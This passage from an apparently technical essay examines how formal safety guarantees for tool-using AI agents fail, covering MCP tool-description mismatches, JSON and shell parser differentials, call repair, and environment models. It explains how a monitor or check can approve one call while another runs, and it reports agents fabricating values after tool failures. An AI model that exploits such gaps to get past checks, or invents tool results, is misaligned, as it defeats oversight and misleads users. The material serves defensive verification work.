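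$$\text{DCI}(T) := (\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \;\lor\; (\Psi_{\text{act}} \not\subseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}})$$

The first half of the definition roughly corresponds to a false $Q$ and the second half to an incomplete $M$. The second half does not count a tool as inconsistent for having fewer effects than its description lists, which suits a safety proof. The definition does not treat preconditions separately.

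Shi and colleagues divide the first half into four subtypes and the second into three. Some tools fit more than one.

| Subtype | Mismatch | A tool they found |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | The code does more than the description covers | A tool for saving generated code to a file also changes the file's permissions |
| Overclaimed functionality | The code lacks something in the description | A trading tool's description promises a request for the user's approval, but the code submits the order directly |
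| Misclaimed functionality | The code does a different job | A "weather forecast" tool looks up exchange rates |
| Ambiguous functionality | The description is too vague to identify the job | A tool to "process some data" inserts two values into a fixed sentence |
| Resource overconsumption | The code has a large cost that the description omits | A tool that returns a document's text also leaves intermediate files on the disk |
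| State mutation | The code makes a lasting change that the description omits | The salaries tool saves whatever changes a command makes |
| Data leakage | The code sends out sensitive data without disclosing it | A tool for "local" PDF conversion uploads the file to an outside service |

DCIChecker is a program built to check thousands of tools. It finds each tool in a server's source code and gathers the functions that the tool calls, up to three levels deep, along with any sensitive operations such as network requests. It then prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, once to ask whether the description and code are consistent and once to ask whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, even just in the subtype, a third prompt has the model weigh the two explanations and decide.

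Asking both questions makes a large difference. On a sample of real tools, asking only the first question found 47% of the inconsistencies. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of the inconsistencies it flagged were not real. Existing security scanners did much worse, though most of them were not designed for this task. The better of two MCP scanners flagged 50 of 197 confirmed inconsistencies.

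The sample consisted of 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Human reviewers rejected 8 of the flags and found 5 inconsistencies among the passed tools, so precision was 96.0% and recall was 97.5%. The sample overstates recall for the full survey, where only about a ninth of the tools were flagged. If DCIChecker misses 5 inconsistencies in every 200 tools it passes, it missed nearly 400 in the survey and caught about 83% of the inconsistencies. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but the published rates of inconsistency are probably somewhat low.

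DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools, or 9.93%. It flagged 11.2% of the 17,030 tools that had a description to compare. Mismatched functionality accounted for 75.2% of the flagged cases and undeclared side effects for 24.8%. The largest subtype was overclaimed functionality, at 35.4%.

Undeclared side effects most directly undermine a guarantee that something never happens. They were the main problem in about 470 tools, or nearly 3% of those with a description. Overclaiming can be just as harmful if the missing feature is a safeguard, as with the trading tool. In many other cases, overclaiming only makes the agent fail at its task, which no safety theorem rules out.

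Only 8.3% of servers had three or more inconsistent tools, but these servers contained 60.3% of the cases. Still, 775 servers, or 35%, had at least one inconsistent tool. Someone who picked three servers at random would have a 73% chance of including at least one of those 775, although careful users presumably choose better.

Most of these mismatches can be explained without an attacker. A developer may change the code without updating the description, or describe a planned feature and never build it. Shi and colleagues suggest that many overclaims describe such unbuilt features. In servers with several inconsistent tools, about two-thirds of the cases belonged to that server's most common subtype, which they attribute to shared habits and templates. DCIChecker cannot determine intent, so they do not report how many mismatches were deliberate. Intent makes no difference to a proof, because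 any error in $M$ invalidates step 2.

In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a broader range of defects in 10,831 servers, including some not written in Python. They found 931 cases where the description omitted behaviour, 773 where it omitted side effects and 572 where it described behaviour that did not exist. A further 3,449 descriptions gave a parameter the wrong meaning, which can also lead to a misread call. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to identify the problems, so these counts are less reliable than DCIChecker's.

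Their experiments also suggest why developers have little reason to list side effects. The model chose a tool 11.6 percentage points more often when the description made clear what the tool was for and when to use it. Accurate descriptions raised selection by 8.8 points, and complete ones, which include side effects, by only 5.9. A developer who wants agents to use a tool therefore gains most from describing its purpose well, but a proof depends on the description also listing everything else the tool does.

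### What MCP's own annotations are worth

MCP lets developers attach four yes-or-no annotations to a tool: whether it is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with an open-ended set of outside systems. The defaults are cautious, so if a developer leaves the annotations out, the client (the part of the scaffold that talks to servers) should assume that the tool may make destructive changes.

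The current revision of the standard, from July 2026, tells clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). Each client has to decide which servers to trust, and the standard's maintainers observe that most clients trust any server that someone has installed (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). The maintainers also distinguish hints from contracts. If a proposed annotation is useful only when it is true, they want the system that runs or authorises the tool to enforce it instead. By that test, MCP provides only a hint where step 2 of the derivation needs a contract.

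The annotations are also too coarse for most proofs. "Read-only" can express $M(x)=\varnothing$, but no annotation can express that a call deletes only the database named in its arguments. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the annotations of 98,291 tools on public servers. One publisher, which sets all four annotations on every tool, accounted for 45% of the collection. Among the rest, about half the tools had at least one annotation. Only 3.1% of all the tools were annotated as potentially destructive.

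Even accurate annotations often go unused. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined 41 open-source scaffolds and toolkits for building them, and in 39 a "destructive" annotation didn't change how an ordinary call ran. They also calculated that if all 41 asked a person before running any tool not annotated as safe, the call would still run unapproved in 5.4% of pairings between a scaffold and a destructive tool, because the developer had annotated the tool as read-only or non-destructive. Including destructive tools that their automatic search had missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%.

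Not all of those annotations are false. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, whereas MCP contrasts "destructive" changes with ones that only add something. A developer could reasonably label a messaging tool as destructive or as additive. A proof that relies on the label needs everyone who applies it to use the same precise definition.

### What reading the code would miss

DCIChecker reads a server's code, but many tools do little more than forward a request to a service run by another company. An inspector could find that the code matches the description and still be wrong about what a call will do.

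**Services that change.** *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) recorded the replies of 59 tools on 16 public servers, then repeated the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools' replies changed by more than normal variation, although the servers' version numbers stayed the same. Three of these tools reported the weather, so their replies were supposed to change. A fourth recommends pages of Amazon's documentation. Its replies drifted gradually, and by day 55 they differed from the originals as much as the measure allowed. The other three tools changed after the researchers reinstalled the same versions, apparently because the installer chose a different release of a supporting library.

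None of the seven changes looked malicious, and the last three affected only the wording of error messages. Chen and colleagues tested only read-only tools and compared only their replies, so the study does not show how often side effects change.

A tool call can partly fail. A single request to S3, Amazon's file storage service, can delete up to 1,000 files, and the reply lists the outcome for each. If some deletions fail, a tool that checks only the status of the whole request will still report that every file was deleted. The contract for such a tool has to allow for every mixture of outcomes, or the proof will be about a state that doesn't exist.

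**Retries that repeat an action.** If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the scaffold cannot tell this from a payment that failed. Trofimov and Novikov describe the risk of each response: the scaffold may pay twice if it tries again, leave the invoice unpaid if it assumes success, or get back money it never spent if it requests a refund. In Khan's crash tests, agent frameworks did repeat actions.

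A service can prevent double payment by accepting a unique key with each request and ignoring a second request with the same key. MCP's annotation for tools that are safe to call repeatedly has no field for such a key. MCP also has no standard way to check whether an earlier call took effect, except an experimental feature for checking on long-running tasks, which fails if the task's identifier is lost.

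**Delayed consistency.** Large services keep several copies of their data, and an update may take time to reach them all. Until December 2020, Amazon's documentation for S3 warned that a program might still receive a file for a while after deleting it. Amazon then removed the delay. The same kind of delay could be dangerous for the database agent. A colleague might change a label from "test" to "production", and the listing tool might return the old label a second later, even though the tool's code and the colleague's change were both correct. A contract for the listing tool would have to state how old its answer may be.

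**Success reported for work not done.** *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (2026) reports an audit of 15 scientific tools, which found 91 failures where a call seemed to succeed although information or functions were missing. Of these, 52 arose in the services' own interfaces and 25 in the wrappers, the code that connects a service to an agent. Checking wrapper code against its description could catch some of the 25 but would miss most of the 52.

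Language models can make a silent tool failure worse. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that when a tool failed, agents made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. They did this mainly when the tool's reply didn't show that the call had failed. Adding one sentence to the instructions cut the rate to about a tenth.

A proof that allows the model to write anything already covers invented values in the model's text, but its guarantee can still fail if the scaffold relies on a false report from a tool. Suppose a rule permits deleting a test database only after a successful backup. If the backup tool reports success after copying only half the tables, the scaffold records the condition as met and allows the deletion.

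### Pinned versions

Pinning a tool means that the scaffold uses one exact version of it and does not update it automatically. This gives a reviewer a fixed version to examine, which matters because tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked a set of servers and found that later versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

Some updates let a tool do more without breaking anything. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined 580 updates to tools' input formats that kept every old call valid, and classed 14.5% as widening what the tool could do. Almost three-quarters of these came from two packages, one of which had added arguments for local file paths to 37 of its tools. Pinning would block such an update until someone had reviewed it.

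A pin covers only the software it names. A remote service can still change, and the three tools that changed after reinstallation show that supporting libraries may change too. A pin also preserves existing faults, so anyone who pinned DBHub to version 0.22.2 would keep the broken read-only mode until they changed the pin.

### Contract tests

A contract test calls the tool and checks whether $Q$ and $M$ hold. For the delete tool, an engineer could set up a spare server with three databases, delete one, and check that the contents of the other two haven't changed. This would catch a tool that always deletes every database on the server, but it might miss one that does so only when two databases share a storage volume, unless the engineer recreated that arrangement.

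Chen and colleagues built an automatic version of such a test. Their program sends a tool up to 512 varied requests while people still trust it, and stores the replies. Before an agent uses the tool later, the program repeats the requests and refuses the tool if the answers have changed too much. If a changed tool answers a fraction $\varphi$ of requests differently, the chance that $m$ random requests include at least one of them is

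$$1-(1-\varphi)^m$$

If the tool misbehaves on 1 in 20 requests ($\varphi = 1/20$), 64 requests give a 96% chance of triggering the misbehavior at least once. If it misbehaves on only 1 in 10,000, 512 requests give a chance of about 5%. Detecting the change can take more requests than this, because the program has to tolerate some normal variation.

In a trial with 16 agent tasks, Chen and colleagues secretly replaced trustworthy tools with ones that gave some wrong answers. Their tests reduced the number of wrong answers reaching the agent from 93 to 20, and the number of affected tasks from 15 to 9. The remaining wrong answers came from two tools whose faults the test requests never triggered. One of these tools did calculations on stored data, but the test requests referred to data that nobody had stored, so the good and bad versions returned the same error message.

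These tests compare replies, so they cover $Q$ much better than $M$. A tool that answers correctly but also sends a copy of the user's messages to a stranger would pass. To test $M$, an engineer has to watch files, databases and network traffic while the tool runs, and can only watch the places they think of. Chen and colleagues restrict their requests to read-only tools and isolated copies to avoid deleting real data.

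### Checking code at registration

Shi and colleagues recommend that registries, the public catalogues of MCP servers, require evidence that descriptions match the code before listing a server. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found no tool definitions in any of the official registry's 72,606 version records, because the registry's format has no place for them. The registry would have to start collecting tool descriptions before it could check them.

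For a server that runs on its owner's computers, the registry would also need the source code and some assurance that the owner runs that code. Even then, the result could go out of date. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) measured how registry descriptions changed over 89 days, but acknowledges that nobody has measured how often live tools need another scan.

Kim and Kang show that checking each new release of a tool can take little human work. Their four reviewed profiles extract a tool's relevant effects from its source code. Of 32 official releases, 29 needed no changes to a profile, and a person had to review the other three. Someone still has to decide which effects each profile extracts, and its output would omit any others.

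### Narrow credentials

Limiting a tool's credentials, the accounts and keys it uses, can keep the tool within $M$, while the other remedies are meant to check whether it will stay there. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, advises that a server's access token should grant access only to what the server's tools need, with separate routes for reading and writing.

This repairs the derivation about the query tool. Let $W(c)$ be everything on the database server that an account $c$ has permission to change. The server rejects any change outside $W(c)$, whatever code the tool contains. If the engineer gives the tool a read-only account, then $W(c)=\varnothing$ and step 3 follows for the databases without relying on the tool's label. The salaries tool could still accept a command to delete data, but the command would fail. The proof now depends on the database server enforcing permissions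 and on the engineer having set them correctly, both of which are easier to test than the behaviour of arbitrary code.

An account on the database server limits only what happens on that server, so it would not stop the PDF tool from uploading a document or the code-saving tool from changing a file's permissions. Preventing those actions requires restrictions on network and file access, which MCP's maintainers also recommend over annotations for anyone who needs a guarantee.

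Narrow credentials help less when a tool needs dangerous permissions to do its job, as the delete tool does. If its account covered only the test server, the tool could not delete databases on the production server. But it could still delete the wrong test databases, and the guarantee for production data would depend on nobody keeping any on the test server.

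## Whether the call that was checked is the call that runs

A delete tool that works exactly as described can still delete the wrong database if it interprets the request differently from the scaffold. The scaffold checks its own interpretation of a tool call, and the tool then separately interprets the message it receives. The call assumption is that the two interpretations match.

### One call in six forms

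Suppose the delete tool takes a database offline for some number of days before erasing it, and the model calls the tool on an old test database. The call changes form several times before it reaches the tool.

| Form | What it looks like | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | A series of numbers, each standing for a word or part of a word | The model |
| Text | `{"database": "orders_old", "days": 30}` | The program that runs the model |
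| Parsed object | Two names with their values, a string and a number | The scaffold's parser |
| Validated object | The same, with the types checked and a missing argument filled in: `server` is `test-1` | The scaffold |
| Serialized message | Text again, inside a request to the tool | The scaffold |
| The tool's reading | A new object, with the tool's own defaults | The tool's parser |

The text in the second row is in JSON, a format for structured data that MCP also uses for its messages.

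A scaffold normally checks the validated object, and nothing checks the call again after that. Only mistakes made after the check can break the guarantee, because the scaffold checks a call that was garbled earlier like any other.

Let $v$ be the object that the scaffold checked, $w(v)$ the message it writes, and $r_{\text{tool}}$ the tool's way of reading messages. For every $v$ that the scaffold permits, the proof needs

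$$r_{\text{tool}}(w(v)) = v$$

Some scaffolds check the parsed object but then forward the model's original text $b$. In that case the proof needs the tool's reading of $b$ to equal the scaffold's:

$$r_{\text{tool}}(b) = r_{\text{scaffold}}(b)$$

A parser differential occurs when two components accept the same bytes but read them differently. If the tool rejects the message instead, the call fails and nothing happens, which violates no safety guarantee. The bug report *Numeric parameters inside nested arrays coerced to boolean* describes such a harmless failure. A user asked an assistant for an invoice with a quantity of 1, and the accounting server received a true-or-false value instead of the number. The server validated its input strictly and refused the call, but a more lenient server might have guessed a quantity.

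Safety does not strictly require the tool to interpret a call exactly as the checker did, as long as the tool's interpretation would also have passed the check. But someone would have to prove this again for every new policy, and a person's approval covers only the call that the person saw.

### How two readers of JSON can disagree

The current JSON standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), lists several kinds of text that different programs read differently.

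A JSON object can repeat a name, as in `{"days": 7, "days": 30}`. The JSON standard recommends unique names but does not require them, and Bray calls the behaviour of software that receives repeated names "unpredictable". Many programs keep only the last value, some report an error, and some return every pair. sky1e (March 2026) reported in *Lix JSON parser silently accepts duplicate object keys* that the package manager Lix keeps the last value. The database system MySQL used to keep the first, according to Hatlen (2017) in *Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*. If a scaffold keeps the first value and a tool keeps the last, the scaffold checks a request for 7 days and the tool carries out one for 30.

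The rule on repeated names in JSON is unlikely to get stricter soon. A parallel JSON standard does not restrict them. Fótyék (2025), in *RFC Errata*, reported the mismatch between the two standards as an error in October 2025, but the reviewer rejected the report the next day.

Programs can also read the same large number differently. JSON sets no limit on the size of numbers, but many programs store every number in a 64-bit floating-point format that cannot represent all large integers. Bray therefore promises exact agreement only for integers between $-(2^{53}-1)$ and $2^{53}-1$. If a database has the identifier 9007199254740993, a program that uses this format will read 9007199254740992, which may be the identifier of another database. Chainlink's documentation warns that version 1.6 of jq, a common command-line tool for JSON, rounds large integers even when it only passes data along,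 while version 1.7 preserves them unless it does arithmetic on them. A screen that rounds numbers would also show the wrong identifier to the person approving the deletion.

Programs also differ on whether capital letters matter. A test file for the JSON library of the Go programming language shows that version 1 matches the name `fielda` to the field `FieldA`, while version 2 requires an exact match by default. If the model writes `"Days": 30`, a program using version 1 reads a request for 30 days. In version 2, `Days` is an unknown name, and according to Go's documentation, the library ignores unknown names unless the programmer asks it to reject them. The program then uses its default number of days.

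The scaffold and the tool can use different defaults even when every parser is correct. Suppose the model leaves out the `server` argument. The scaffold fills in `test-1`, finds that `orders` on that server has the label "test", and permits the call, but it forwards the model's original text. The tool then fills in its own default, the production server. This is one way the name "orders" can refer to a test database when the scaffold checks the call and a production database when the tool runs it.

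Finally, JSON allows more than one spelling of the same string, so a backslash can appear as `\\` or as `\u005C`. Bray points out that programs comparing strings before decoding them may treat equal strings as different. In the database scaffold, a missed match leads only to a refusal, because the scaffold rejects any name that isn't in its listing. A scaffold that instead blocked production names and allowed everything else would let through any production name it failed to match.

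### Parsers that depend on timing

A model writes its output token by token, and the program that runs it usually streams the text to the scaffold in small pieces. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a problem that arose when the company connected its coding models to the parsers in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. The parsers relied on each piece containing exactly one token. But vLLM merges pieces when the model produces text faster than the receiver takes it in, and some methods of speeding up a model produce several tokens at once. When a piece contained more than one token, the parser could produce an invalid tool call.

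Special markers separate the parts of the model's output, such as its reasoning and its tool calls. If a piece contained a marker and the beginning of the next part, the parser silently dropped everything after the marker. This looked exactly like the model misusing its markers, which helps explain why people had rarely reported the fault. Another parser searched the entire conversation for the marker that ends the reasoning, so it could find one from an earlier turn and treat the current reasoning as finished when it wasn't. Poolside contributed corrected parsers to vLLM.

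The same tokens could therefore yield different calls depending on how fast they arrived. If a single parser runs before the check, this makes the agent less reliable but does not invalidate a guarantee. It becomes a safety problem if a second component parses the text separately. If a monitor reads the complete output while the scaffold reads it in pieces, the monitor may approve a call that the scaffold never sends and miss the call that it does send.

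### Repairing broken calls

Many scaffolds try to rescue a malformed call. Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen (2026), in *PDE-Agents*, built a group of agents that set up and run heat-flow simulations. They wanted the scaffold to work with several families of models, one of which writes its tool calls as ordinary text and not in the field reserved for them. The scaffold therefore tries four things in order:

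1. It parses the whole text as JSON.
2. It looks for JSON inside a block that the model has formatted as code.
3. It takes the first stretch of text in curly brackets.
4. It assumes that the text broke off early, adds the missing closing brackets, and falls back on pattern matching if that fails.

These steps are sensible, but they involve guessing. If a model explains why it will *not* make a call and writes the call out as an example, the third step can turn the example into a request. If the text breaks off at `{"database": "orders_old", "days": 3`, the fourth step closes the bracket and produces a valid request for 3 days, although the model may have been about to write 30.

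When the scaffold repairs a call before checking it, the theorem applies to the repaired call. The request for 3 days has to pass the same rules as any other, so the guarantee holds. The developer can no longer assume that the action is the one the model requested, but safety proofs never guaranteed that.

Repairing a call after the check is different, because the check runs on the unrepaired call. Adhikari and colleagues found that a newer model sometimes encodes its arguments twice, so a tool receives a string containing the object's text instead of an object with named fields. They changed each tool to unwrap such strings until it reaches the object. Their aim was compatibility rather than proof, and the fix achieves it. But if a verified check were placed in front of these tools, a rule about the `days` field would find no such field, because the check would receive only a string. The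 tool would then unwrap the string and find `days` inside.

Let $P$ be the property that the check establishes and $\rho$ the repair. The check proves $P(v)$, but the tool executes $\rho(v)$, so the guarantee needs $P(\rho(v))$, which nobody has proved. The developer can either prove that $P(v)$ implies $P(\rho(v))$ for every $v$ or move the repair before the check. Moving the repair is nearly always easier.

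### Why shell commands are the hardest case

Two careful programs can parse JSON text the same way, as intended, but the meaning of a shell command depends on the computer that runs it. In one incident that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` but did not escape the tilde, so it deleted the user's home directory instead.

The harmless command `ls` shows the same thing. `ls '~'` lists a file named `~`, while `ls ~` lists the contents of the home directory. Under The Open Group's standard for Unix-like shells (2024), the shell replaces an unquoted tilde at the start of a word with the value of the variable `HOME`, which an earlier command may have changed. If `HOME` is unset, the standard does not specify the result. Bash, a widely used shell, substitutes the home directory of the user running it, according to GNU's *Tilde Expansion*.

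The tilde is only one of several things that a shell replaces before it runs a command. It goes through them in a fixed order:

1. It replaces tildes, variables, arithmetic, and commands embedded in the text, whose output it inserts in their place.
2. It splits the results of some of these replacements into separate words, usually at the spaces.
3. It replaces patterns such as `a*` with the names of matching files.
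4. It removes the quotation marks.

The order can surprise even experienced users. In *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, Greenberg and Blatt (2019) set a variable `usr` to `root` and then run `echo ~$usr`. In their example, this prints `~root`, although one might expect the home directory of the user `root`. The current standard leaves this result unspecified too. Greenberg and Blatt also mention a script for the games platform Steam that wiped people's hard drives because its programmer had misunderstood these replacements.

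The effect of a command depends on both its text and the state of the computer when it runs, including the variables, the current folder and the files in it. A check of the text alone has to be right for every possible state, which is why filters on command text fail so often. Checking the state too would help only partly. The shell standard requires a shell to run each complete command before it parses the next, so the first line of a script can change what the second line means. And when a command includes the output of another command, the only general way to learn that output is to run the other command.

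Different shells also behave differently. Greenberg and Blatt ran the official test suite on several of them, and out of 418 tests Bash failed 4, dash 20, yash 22, ksh 23 and mksh 35. These versions were from 2019 or earlier, so the exact numbers will have changed. Some differences aren't errors, because the standard left some behavior open. Its relevant parts at that time used the word "unspecified" 70 times and "undefined" 17 times.

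Greenberg and Blatt wrote a mathematical definition of the shell, called Smoosh, that also runs as a shell and passed all 418 tests. With such a definition, a checker could calculate what a command expands to in a given state. Someone would still have to confirm that the shell on the actual computer agrees with Smoosh. The checker also couldn't determine what the programs started by the command will do, because Smoosh's simulator tracks files and folders but not the files' contents, and cannot run other programs.

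It is usually better to avoid the shell. A delete tool that passes its file name argument directly to the operating system treats `~` as an ordinary name. If an agent needs a shell, it is safer for the check to come after the shell has made its replacements. YoloFS has this advantage because, by the time a deletion reaches the filesystem, the shell has replaced the tilde with the path of the home directory.

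### Parsing once and rejecting ambiguity

The simplest way to keep the checker and the tool from interpreting a call differently is to parse it only once. The scaffold parses the model's text, fills in the defaults, checks the result, and passes that same object to the tool as a typed value, meaning one whose structure the programming language enforces. The tool has no text left to interpret, so parser differentials and mismatched defaults disappear. The developer still has to make sure that nothing alters the object between the check and the call.

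This works fully only when the tool runs inside the scaffold. If the tool is on another computer, the scaffold has to send it a message, and should write that message from the checked object instead of forwarding the model's text. This avoids most of the problems, because the new message contains each name only once and states every default explicitly. One must still show that the tool correctly reads the scaffold's messages, but these are far more regular than the text a model might produce.

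A scaffold that has to forward text it did not write can reject anything ambiguous. According to Bray, programs agree when names are unique, strings contain only valid characters, and integers stay within the range above. The developers of Go (2025) note that JSON parsers have generally become stricter, to reduce the chance that two programs both accept a text but interpret it differently. Version 2 of Go's library reports an error for repeated names and invalid characters, and has since become the default (*encoding/json/v2 Waited Five and a Half Years to Become Go’s Default*). The standards allow this strictness. Under TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, a program may limit which valid texts it will process.

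Rejecting an ambiguous call does an agent little harm, since the model can read the error message and try again. But rejection removes only the ambiguities that someone has thought to list. It doesn't address defaults, because a call with a missing argument is still unambiguous JSON.

### A canonical form

A canonical form gives every value exactly one written form. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one for JSON. It forbids repeated names, removes the spaces between elements, sorts the names, and fixes how to write each number and string. For example, `{"days": 30.0, "database": "orders_old"}` becomes `{"database":"orders_old","days":30}`.

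The main use of a canonical form is to show that two components have the same call. When a person approves a deletion, the scaffold can store a fingerprint of the call in canonical form. The component that runs the call computes the fingerprint again and refuses to continue if the two fingerprints differ. This detects any change that a repair step or an intermediate program made after the approval, even if the call has been converted between several formats.

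The scheme has limits, most of which Rundgren and colleagues point out. It uses the same 64-bit number format, so software that rounds 9007199254740993 while reading it will produce the canonical form of 9007199254740992. An approval to delete one of these databases would then match a deletion of the other. To avoid this, the scheme requires programmers to write such numbers as strings. Strings cause a smaller problem. Some parsers turn `"055"` into a number when reading it and later write `"55"`, which changes the fingerprint and causes the call to be refused.

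JSON has no concept of default values, so if a call omits the server, two components can hold identical canonical text and still fill in different servers. The scheme also leaves characters unchanged, so an accented letter stored as one character has a different canonical form from the same letter stored as a plain letter followed by an accent. A tool that treats the two versions as the same name will use one database for both, although the scaffold treats them as separate databases.

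### Verified parsers

Strict rules and canonical forms help only if the programs that implement them have no bugs, and code that reads input often has bugs, as lean-zip's archive parser did. EverParse, a Microsoft Research project, produces parsers with machine-checked proofs. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) extends it to CBOR, a binary format similar to JSON.

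They begin with a mathematical definition of the format. It is a function $p$ that takes a sequence of bytes and either fails or returns a value $v$ together with the number $n$ of bytes it used. A serializer $s$ turns values back into bytes, and they prove that

$$p(s(v)) = (v, \text{length of } s(v))$$

If the scaffold writes its messages with $s$ and the tool reads them with a parser proved to match $p$, then $r_{\text{tool}}(w(v)) = v$ is a theorem rather than an assumption. A programmer can also combine verified parsers for two parts into a verified parser for the pair.

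They prove a second property, called non-malleability. If $p(b_1) = (v, n_1)$ and $p(b_2) = (v, n_2)$, then $n_1 = n_2$ and the two inputs have the same first $n_1$ bytes. In other words, no value has two encodings. This alone would not prevent a parser differential, in which two parsers read the same bytes as different values. Without non-malleability, though, equal calls could have different fingerprints. CBOR as a whole allows several encodings of the same value, but it has a restricted version intended to prevent this, and Ramananandro and colleagues give the first proof that the restricted version succeeds.

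Their tools also cover the structure of particular messages. A developer describes which fields a message has, and a program checks that the description is unambiguous, then generates a parser and serializer in C or Rust with proofs. The basic CBOR library is about as fast as unverified ones.

The more serious obstacle is that both ends must use the verified code. MCP uses JSON, which this work does not cover, and a scaffold's developer usually has no control over the parser in a third-party tool. If the tool reads messages with an ordinary library, the theorem covers only the scaffold's half of the exchange, and the tool's half is at best a stated assumption. The program that translates the verified code into C or Rust is also part of the trusted base.

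### Comparing the two readings directly

When nobody can prove that the readings agree, the scaffold can sometimes compare them during the run. Poolside makes a similar check after every step in training. Its software rebuilds the conversation with the template that its products use, and stops if the result differs by even one character from the text it recorded. A scaffold could have the tool return the call as parsed, with all defaults filled in, and let the tool proceed only if that call equals $v$. This would catch a rounded number or a different default server without a proof about either parser. It requires a tool that offers a preview, and it relies on the tool assumption that the tool then runs the call it previewed.

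Even when the scaffold and the tool use exactly the same name, `orders`, the name can refer to different databases. The scaffold and the tool could look it up in different places, or a colleague could remove the old `orders` after the check and create a new one before the deletion, and the tool would delete the new one. The call should therefore identify the database by something that only one database can have, such as an identifier that the database server assigns and never reuses.

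## Whether the environment matches its model

A unique identifier ensures that the scaffold and the delete tool refer to the same database, but the database may have changed since the scaffold checked it. Other programs and people use the server while the agent works. A proof covers their actions only if its model of the environment allows for them.

### What it means for a model to be faithful

An environment model consists of states and the permitted transitions between them. For the database agent, a state might record which databases exist, the label on each, and which deletions a person has approved. One transition is a person approving a deletion, and another is the delete tool removing a database.

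The real server can be in far more situations than the model has states. Let $\alpha(w)$ be the model state that describes the real situation $w$. Write $w \Rightarrow w'$ if the real situation can change from $w$ to $w'$, and $s \to s'$ if the model permits that transition. The model is faithful if every real transition has a counterpart:

$$w \Rightarrow w' \quad\text{implies}\quad \alpha(w) \to \alpha(w')$$

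Some real changes, such as a disk getting warmer, make no difference to the model state, so the model must also permit standing still.

If the model is faithful, every real run that begins in a situation matching one of the model's starting states has a matching run in the model. A proof that no run of the model reaches a forbidden state then also applies to those runs of the real server, as long as $\alpha$ maps every forbidden situation to a forbidden state.

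The model must include every transition that happens in the environment. It may also permit transitions that never happen, which makes the proof harder but does no other harm.

### One missing transition

Suppose the engineer's model has no transition that changes a label. The proof is short:

1. The scaffold passes on an unapproved deletion only if the listing gave the label "test".
2. No transition changes a label.
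3. So the database still has the label "test" when the delete tool removes it.
4. So no unapproved deletion removes a production database.

On the real server, a recovery program monitors the billing database. If the database fails, the program puts a copy into service and changes the copy's label from "test" to "production". One night it does this while the agent is working.

| Step | Real server | Model |
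|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scaffold lists the databases and stores the label "test" for `billing_copy` | The same |
| 2 | The recovery program puts `billing_copy` into service and changes its label to "production" | No such transition, so the label is still "test" |
| 3 | The delete tool removes a production database that nobody approved for deletion | The delete tool removes a test database |

The theorem still holds for the model, because labels never change in any of the model's runs, and the proof checker correctly accepted the proof. However, step 2 of the proof is false for the server.

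Security engineers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use". The gap between the two is long here because the scaffold relies on labels it stored when it listed the databases, and an agent may work for hours after that. Rereading the label just before the deletion shortens the gap to a fraction of a second, but the label could still change in that time.

If the engineer adds a relabelling transition to the model, the proof fails, and a tool that searches the model's runs will produce the sequence in the table. The engineer can then change the request to "delete this database if its label is still 'test'", which the server carries out as one operation that no other change can interrupt. The recovery program can then act only before this operation, in which case the server refuses the request, or after it, when the copy is already gone. This repair requires the server to store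 the labels itself, because no single operation on the server can cover both the deletion and a label kept in a separate inventory.

### World models in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI"

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for proofs about an AI system's surroundings. In this plan, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm.

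Without a world model, a verifier can only prove properties that relate the system's inputs to its outputs, such as "the scaffold sends no delete call for a database whose stored label is 'production'." Proving that no customer loses data requires a description of what happens after the call. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should overapproximate those effects, permitting more than can really happen.

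They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and code | There is no model to check |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | By its predictions |
| 2 | A trained system that generates models of cause and effect | By testing whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made, such as those in scientific papers |
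| 3 | Models of cause and effect, possibly machine-generated | By a full audit by experts in the subject |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena that follow from fundamental physics | By a formal proof that they are "sound abstractions" |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | There is nothing to check |

A sound abstraction is a probabilistic version of the faithfulness condition above. Only Level 4 requires a proof of it, and even that proof compares the model with the laws of physics as physicists have written them down. Dalrymple and colleagues think those laws are accurate enough for the purpose, provided the specification also keeps the system within conditions where physicists have confirmed them. They place carefully hand-written models, such as those behind aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. Level 3 seems a better fit for an engineer's description of a database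 server, since nobody derives such a description from physics.

People are the hardest part of the world to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They suggest listing things a person might do and proving the system safe for each. Moon and Varshney treat the language model the same way, so a proof could cover any listed action by the engineer's colleagues as well as by the AI.

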